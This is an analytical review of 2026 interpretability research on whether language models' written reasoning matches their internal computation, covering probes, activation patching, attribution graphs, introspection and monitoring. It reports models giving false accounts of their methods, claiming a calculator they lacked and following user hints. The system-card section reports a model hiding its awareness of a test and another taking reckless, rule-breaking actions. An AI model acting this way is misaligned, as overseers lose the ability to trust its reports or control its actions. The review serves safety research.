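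Researchers can stop the model once the probe is 95% confident and use the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, this cut R1's tokens by 67.7% and kept 96.7% of its accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, it cut them by 33.4% with no loss of accuracy, so about a third of the text was unnecessary even on questions where the researchers consider the reasoning genuine. For GPT-OSS, it cut tokens by 61.3% on MMLU and kept 94.9% of the accuracy, and cut them by 26.1% on GPQA Diamond and kept 98.2%.

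### Whether a readable answer is a settled one

A probe might detect only the option that the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which a model weighs several named candidates. They examined Qwen3.5-4B's activations at the token just before it first named a wrong candidate, in reasoning chains where it had not yet named the right one. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right 22.1% of the time, barely above chance.

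This objection doesn't seem to explain the MMLU results. Han and colleagues also trained attention probes on Qwen3-8B's MMLU answers, and there the final answer was much easier to read than the next option. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe beat the best constant guess by 40 percentage points. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe predicted its wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%, so the probe was reading the model's answer rather than solving the question itself.

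Boppana and colleagues tried to rule out the second possibility by training a probe on random labels. The probe performed at about chance, but this control is uninformative because nothing a probe learns from random labels could help it with new questions.

An answer can also be available early without being final. In one example from *Reasoning Theater*, an MMLU question about a line of Python code, R1 at first favoured the answer for Python 2. At step 38 it wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the answer in its text and the probe's prediction changed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the answer a model gives when asked directly usually becomes stably correct only near the end of its chain of thought. The 215 responses in which the probe stayed confident throughout (41% of R1's total) therefore suggest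 an answer settled in advance more strongly than the high accuracy at the start does.

Even for these, nobody changed the signal to see whether the answer would change too. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Therefore I am. I Think*, but on a model's decision whether to use an external tool. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. This is good evidence that an early decision can shape the text that follows, but choosing whether to use a tool may take much less inference than answering a science question.

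### Settled early, but not necessarily retrieved

Boppana and colleagues say the gap is larger on MMLU "likely because" its questions mainly require recall, but they didn't measure this. MMLU's 57 subjects include elementary mathematics and formal logic, where an early answer may well come from inference. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-6 Astra both seem to infer answers without writing anything out, Haiku when it adds numbers and Astra when it answers multi-step questions. If either model then wrote out its steps, a probe might find the answer before the first step.

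Newly written problems that a model can solve without showing its working would help test whether the performativity rate measures recall, because the model can't have memorised the answers. If the rate were as high on these problems as on MMLU, it would not be measuring recall.

The word "performative" also suggests pretence, but the text may be useful even when the answer doesn't change. A model that is 95% sure will be wrong about once in 20 questions if its confidence is accurate, and checking may catch some of those errors. A model may also write out reasons because the prompt asks for them, as the prompts in this study did. *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's shorter summary, says that the researchers don't mean to ascribe deception to models, and that it may be rational for a confident model to continue if only accuracy matters.

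### Where the written steps matter

When a model can't answer a question immediately, at least some of its written reasoning should be necessary. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only chains that made a clear difference to the answer. They cut each chain after every sentence and made the model answer. Its confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, on average nearer the middle of the chain than the end. How early this happened depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. Gemma 4 often reached its answer after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%.

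Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases. When they changed 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95%. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because in the first test they also removed all the later text, where the model might have corrected the error. When they changed half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of cases, so the model was still using that text to some extent, although they call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning without effect.

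Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published in February, measured the effect of individual steps in three smaller models. They introduced an error into one step, such as 15 × 2 = 32, deleted everything after it, and measured the *margin*, which is how far the score of the correct answer exceeds that of its closest rival. Their measure, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), is the percentage of the margin that is lost:

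NLDD = 100 × (original margin − margin after the error) / |original margin|

NLDD is 75 if the margin falls from 4 to 1, and −50 if it rises from 4 to 6. The table gives the average NLDD for each task and, in brackets, the step where an error did the most damage. PrOntoQA is a set of logic problems about invented categories, and the third task is to close a sequence of brackets.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
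|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 8 steps | 96.7 (step 6) | 96.1 (step 5) | 61.5 (step 6) |
| PrOntoQA, 16 steps | 20.6 (step 16) | 84.3 (step 16) | −52.5 (step 11) |
| Brackets, 12 steps | 3.0 (step 11) | 9.5 (step 11) | 12.5 (step 9) |

Ye and colleagues conclude that steps lose their influence after a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. Their table gives little support for such a consistent figure. Only three of the nine peaks in influence fall in that range, and for two of the models on PrOntoQA, influence peaked at the last step, which leaves no later steps to lose influence.

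Deleting the rest of the chain also makes the measure hard to interpret. If step 3 of 8 contains the error, steps 4 to 8 are also removed, so either change could reduce the margin. A small effect late in the chain may mean only that the earlier steps were already sufficient, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. They could have separated the effect of the error from that of the deletion by also cutting a correct chain at the same step.

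The most surprising result is Gemma's on PrOntoQA, where it answered 99% of the questions correctly but errors in its reasoning made it more confident of the right answer. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma had worked out the answer in advance and that the written steps distracted it. A simpler explanation could be the wording of the errors. A typical error changed "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the word "No" may push a model towards answering "False". That would raise its confidence in the right answer whenever that answer was "False", as in the example they print.

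The study's clearest finding is that all three models depended heavily on the written chain for arithmetic. This is expected of Llama 3.1 8B, which solves 85% of GSM8K problems with written steps and only 9% without them.

### Copying a chain's activations into a direct answer

Written steps could help because the model rereads the words, or because writing them gives it time to compute something and carry it in its activations. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tried to transfer the activations without the words. They ran a model on a GSM8K problem with a chain of thought, took the activation at one token, and patched it into the end of a prompt that asked for only the answer.

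For more than 99% of problems, at least one such patch led to the right answer, even when the original chain had ended in a wrong one. But they tried every token at about half of the layers, which means thousands of attempts for a typical problem. When they replaced the activations that had worked with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the right answer.

The patches also rarely transferred a finished answer. In Llama, they succeeded 62.5% of the time when the model wrote out a full chain of thought, but 10.8% of the time when it gave just an answer. Activations from early in the chain worked better than later ones. Many successful patches seem to have made the model start writing out its reasoning even though it was instructed not to.

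Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended this to 25 tasks in November. On average, 17% of the activations from Llama's chains and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B's led to the right answer when patched into the direct prompt. Without a patch, the direct prompt was right 46% and 52% of the time, so a typical patch did more harm than good. Arithmetic was an exception. On GSM8K, 26% of Llama's activations led to the right answer, compared with 9% accuracy for the unpatched prompt.

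Mehrafarin and Konstas then averaged the activations that had worked for a question and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. They turned the direct prompt's last activation to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose to 85% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, compared with 69% and 77% with an ordinary chain of thought. The models wrote an average of 19 tokens, about a tenth as many as before.

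However, the researchers needed the correct answer to know which activations had worked. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes", the direction is built from activations that made the model say "yes", minus some that mostly made it say "no", so it may simply push the model towards "yes". Directions averaged over a whole task gave no improvement, and neither did a program trained to predict the direction from the direct prompt. Both failures would be expected if each direction carried the answer to its own question.

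A good control would be to pick a wrong answer for each question and build the direction from activations that led to it. If the model then gave the wrong answer just as reliably, the method would be supplying answers instead of uncovering solutions the model already had.

The arithmetic results are harder to dismiss in this way, because the models still wrote out calculations. In one problem, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. Llama answered 121 when it had to respond immediately, but with the direction it wrote "$21 + $50 = $71". On GSM8K problems, Llama with the direction used 39 tokens on average, compared with 179 in a normal chain, and was about as accurate. So most of the words in the normal chain were probably unnecessary, but the model still seemed to need a few written steps.

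## Checking a model's stated reasoning against its computation

After Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got that answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. In fact, it had estimated the size of the sum and looked up the last digit. The researchers recomputed the model's attribution graph for this longer conversation and found the same features.

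The reply is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to find that the sum ends in 5. But nothing in the graph corresponds to the carried 1 or to 3 + 5 + 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic by a different process, so its explanations need not match its computation.

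This explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have affected it, whereas the steps in a chain of thought come before the answer and the model can use them.

### A square root, a cosine and a hint

Lindsey and colleagues traced single steps in three of Haiku's chains of thought. In one, the model found the square root of 0.64 using the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one.

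The third problem required the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 next, so it gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 doesn't look suspicious.

| Problem | What the model wrote | Where the number came from in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | The square root of 64 is 8 | The 64, through features for its square root |
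| Cosine of 23,423 | A calculator gave the value | No calculation found, apparently a guess |
| Cosine of 23,423, with a hint | The cosine is 0.8 | The user's 4, divided by 5 |

To test the account of the hinted problem, the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5. Each change moved the model away from 0.8. They also varied the suggested answer. On the cosine problem, the chain of thought always ended at the user's suggestion. On a square root problem with a similar hint, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

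Varying the hint provides strong evidence without requiring access to the model's activations. The graph also shows the route by which the hint affected the written step.

The evidence that the model guessed the cosine when it had no hint is weaker, because it rests on finding no calculation in an incomplete graph. Lindsey and colleagues accept that the model may have done something they couldn't see, such as favouring values near 1 and −1, which are the most common cosines of random numbers. Their method also can't explain why the model used the hint when it had one, because it doesn't trace what determines where the model attends.

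### Correct, inferred and honestly reported

A step can be correct, inferred or accurately described without having the other two properties. Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 was correct and inferred, but its account of the method was false. A pupil who misremembers 7 × 8 as 54 and says they recalled it gives an accurate account of a wrong answer reached without inference. A model that recalls a leaked answer and invents a derivation for it is correct, but it did not infer the answer and its account is false. Performative reasoning, which continues after the model has settled on an answer, can consist of correct steps that played no part in producing that answer.

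A model that gives an inaccurate report may be unable to give an accurate one, so the inaccuracy alone doesn't show that it is lying. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished altered runs from normal ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). Yet in two of the models, a probe detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy (chance is 50%). After fine-tuning on this task, one model classified all 200 test runs correctly.

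The information was therefore present, but the models' answers didn't reflect it. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer, although it gave a lower confidence after an alteration (AUROC 0.647). An artificial disturbance is unlike an ordinary step of arithmetic, so these models may be better at reporting what they normally do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can describe their internal states accurately, but not consistently.

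A model's report about itself can also be accurate for the wrong reason. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer only because it learned this from its training text. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore looked for a causal link between a process and the model's description of it. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters with random preferences, but never to describe those preferences. One example is how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise and price of a washing machine.

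An early version of the model chose well, but the correlation between its descriptions and its choices was only 0.25. In a later version it was 0.83. The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, starting one of each pair from the early version and the other from the later one. For each model, they measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for describing. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in the models that described themselves accurately and 0.08 in the others.

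This would be expected if accurate descriptions draw on the same stored preferences as the choices do. But every accurate model was built on the later version and every inaccurate one on the early version, so the measure may be detecting some other effect of the extra training. Better support comes from a separate experiment, in which Qwen3-14B described its preferences much more accurately when the researchers trained only its first 10 to 20 layers than when they trained all 40. This suggests that later layers can describe a preference only if earlier ones store it.

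### Judging steps by their graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether a program could use attribution graphs to find wrong steps without a person reading each graph. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B with *transcoders*, networks that imitate an MLP layer with a few active features. They then computed a graph for each written step and summarised it in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected. A classifier learned to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct. The table gives its AUROC:

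| Tested on | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Trained on all three | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The best competing methods used the model's output scores. Ordinary probes did worse, scoring between 0.53 and 0.56. The graphs contain information about errors, especially in arithmetic, but that information differs between tasks. The classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on GSM8K, even though solving those word problems is largely arithmetic.

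On arithmetic, the graph's structure contributed less to the score than the activity and influence of its features. Removing the measures of how features were connected lowered the score from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the measures of how active and influential they were lowered it to 0.883. The main comparison does not include a classifier trained on the text of the steps. Steps with more numbers and brackets are probably harder and may also activate more features, so some of the signal could come from difficulty.

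A classifier with a fairly good score can still be of little practical use when errors are rare. Only 0.2% of the steps in the Boolean problems were wrong. To catch 95% of them, the classifier would also have to flag 79% of the correct steps, so only about one in 400 flagged steps would be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct mistakes. Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98, and got 105. The classifier flagged the second step, and the researchers traced the error to a highly active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

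The multiplication feature evidently affected what the model wrote. But only an addition and a multiplication remained at that point, so blocking one would make the other likely, regardless of what had caused the mistake. Two corrections are also too few to show how often the method would work, and Zhao and colleagues say it needs too much computation to be a practical verifier.

The method also checks only whether a step is correct. When Llama wrote 7 × 14 = 98, it presumably did multiply 7 by 14, so the step matched its computation even though it came at the wrong time.

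### Finding where a solution fails

In October 2026, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether probes could find the step that ruins a long solution. They gave hard mathematics problems to Qwen3 models with four and eight billion weights. To locate the failure, they cut each wrong solution at many points and had the model continue several times from each one. If Vₜ is the share of continuations from point *t* that reach the right answer, the best share still to come is

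V*ₜ = the largest value of V at point *t* or later

A solution becomes unrecoverable at the first point where V* is 10% or less. Suppose the shares at six successive points are 60%, 50%, 0%, 30%, 0% and 0%. The solution becomes unrecoverable at the fifth point, not the third, because the model still has a 30% chance at the fourth.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage was below the 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to require before concluding that a probe used information in the activations.

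The probe was also poor at catching solutions that a single step had ruined. In the larger model, it rated 81% of them at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of wrong solutions that had remained recoverable throughout. A second probe read the same activations but was trained differently, and it rated the ruined solutions lower than the recoverable ones. The ranking therefore depends on the probe's training as well as on what the activations contain.

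The researchers tested whether probes could locate the failure better than a rule that always points to the same fraction of the way through a solution. In the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the step that ruined the solution didn't beat this rule in any of ten runs. An average of several such probes did beat it, but only with one of two training settings.

Problems with the data may partly explain this. The researchers estimated some shares from as few as four continuations, and for about half of the solutions, the activations they had stored for the last step came from an earlier step. A better probe might still succeed. For now, a monitor can sometimes detect that a solution is wrong but can't reliably locate the error.

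### What a check on honesty needs

Researchers can check a written step only if it makes a specific claim that could be false, such as "I carried the 1." A statement like "I considered the problem carefully" is too vague to check.

Researchers also need a signal tied to the specific claim they are checking. A general score for reasoning or correctness wouldn't show whether Haiku carried the 1, but swapping features could. If researchers replaced its feature for 6 + 9 with one for 1 + 2, the sum would end in 3 and there would be nothing to carry. If Haiku used the school method, it should then answer 83, because the tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to 8. If it picks the number ending in 3 that is closest to its estimate of 92, it should answer 93.

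To measure how often a detector is right, researchers need cases where they already know what influenced the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) produced such cases in *Catching rationalization in the act* by asking three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "An expert indicates the answer is A." They labelled a model's reasoning "motivated" if the hint changed its answer to the hinted option, and "aligned" if it chose that option either way. They kept only chains of thought that didn't mention the hint.

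At the end of the chain, a probe distinguished the two groups better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole text. Even before the model had written anything, a probe did about as well as GPT-5 nano did with the full chain. In Qwen3-8B, a probe could also identify which answer the hint had suggested. On one set of questions, it was 99% accurate at the start of the chain, close to chance in the middle and 95% accurate near the end. This suggests that the model returned to the hint when it was about to answer.

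These probes may be detecting whether the model's activations also favour a different answer, rather than motivated reasoning itself. This could work because an aligned hint agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway, which is often correct, while a motivated answer is more likely to be wrong. A fairer test would use only hints that point to wrong answers, so that in the aligned cases the model would have made the same mistake without the hint.

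Finally, the check has to keep working as the model changes. In the experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, the accuracy of the model's self-descriptions changed greatly between two stages of the same training run, while its choices improved only modestly. Internal signals can change too, as Nabi found for the direction said to separate reasoning from recall. Developers would therefore have to retest a detector on known cases after each round of training.

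Developers could instead train models to describe themselves better. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) rewarded models for explanations that agreed with the results of interpretability methods. It found evidence that the explanations drew on the models' privileged access to their own mechanisms. But training a model on any signal can make that signal unreliable, because the model may learn to score well on it without becoming more honest.

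### False alarms

Suppose that models invent 2% of their written steps, and that a detector catches 95% of invented steps and correctly clears 95% of genuine ones. Among 10,000 steps, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented steps | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Genuine steps | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms, or about 28%, would be right, because genuine steps are so much more common that false alarms on 5% of them outnumber all the invented steps. If the errors were independent, a chain of 50 genuine steps would have a 92% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

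No detector in these studies has come close to such accuracy. In arithmetic, where Zhao and colleagues got their best results, catching 95% of the wrong steps also meant flagging 37% of the correct ones. If a detector of invented steps performed equally well, only about 5% of the steps it flagged would be invented.

### How much weight internal signals can bear

The detector in this example is useful despite its false alarms. A flagged step would be 14 times as likely to be invented as an average step, and an unflagged step would have only a 0.1% chance. If a second detector were equally accurate and made independent errors, 88% of the steps that both flagged would be invented. Someone reading only the text would have little reason to doubt Haiku's account of 36 + 59, because it describes a correct method and gives the right answer.

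However, two detectors' errors are often correlated, especially if both detectors respond to the same wording. Current methods also miss a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their methods found no problem, that would be only "a very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only a few dozen words, while a chain of thought can run to thousands.

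A positive finding can therefore be much stronger evidence than a negative one. Predictions from the graph for the hinted cosine held up when the researchers suppressed features and varied the hint. Tests like these are well worth running when a detector flags a chain of thought, but the fact that a detector has not flagged it is a poor reason to trust it.

### Use by developers in 2026

Anthropic has begun to use internal evidence when it assesses new models. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes experiments that used attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and "activation oracles" as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

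The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6. In an invented scenario, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him, and its visible reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But when Anthropic used a system that turns the model's activations into text, the text suggested that the model had recognised the test.

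One part of that system describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain some information about the activation, but it could still include invented details.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes automated monitoring of activations. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and the company's analysis indicated that the model was aware that it was breaking rules as it did so. The model was also sometimes aware of being evaluated without writing that it was. Its reasoning text was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, so other evidence is more useful. Mythos 5's interview responses repeatedly included requests for researchers to check its self-reports against its internal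 states.

These findings concern information missing from the models' outputs, such as awareness of being tested. Detecting an omission is easier in one respect than verifying a reasoning step, because the monitor can check for the same few concepts in every conversation. Verifying claims like "I carried the 1" would require a different signal for each kind of step.
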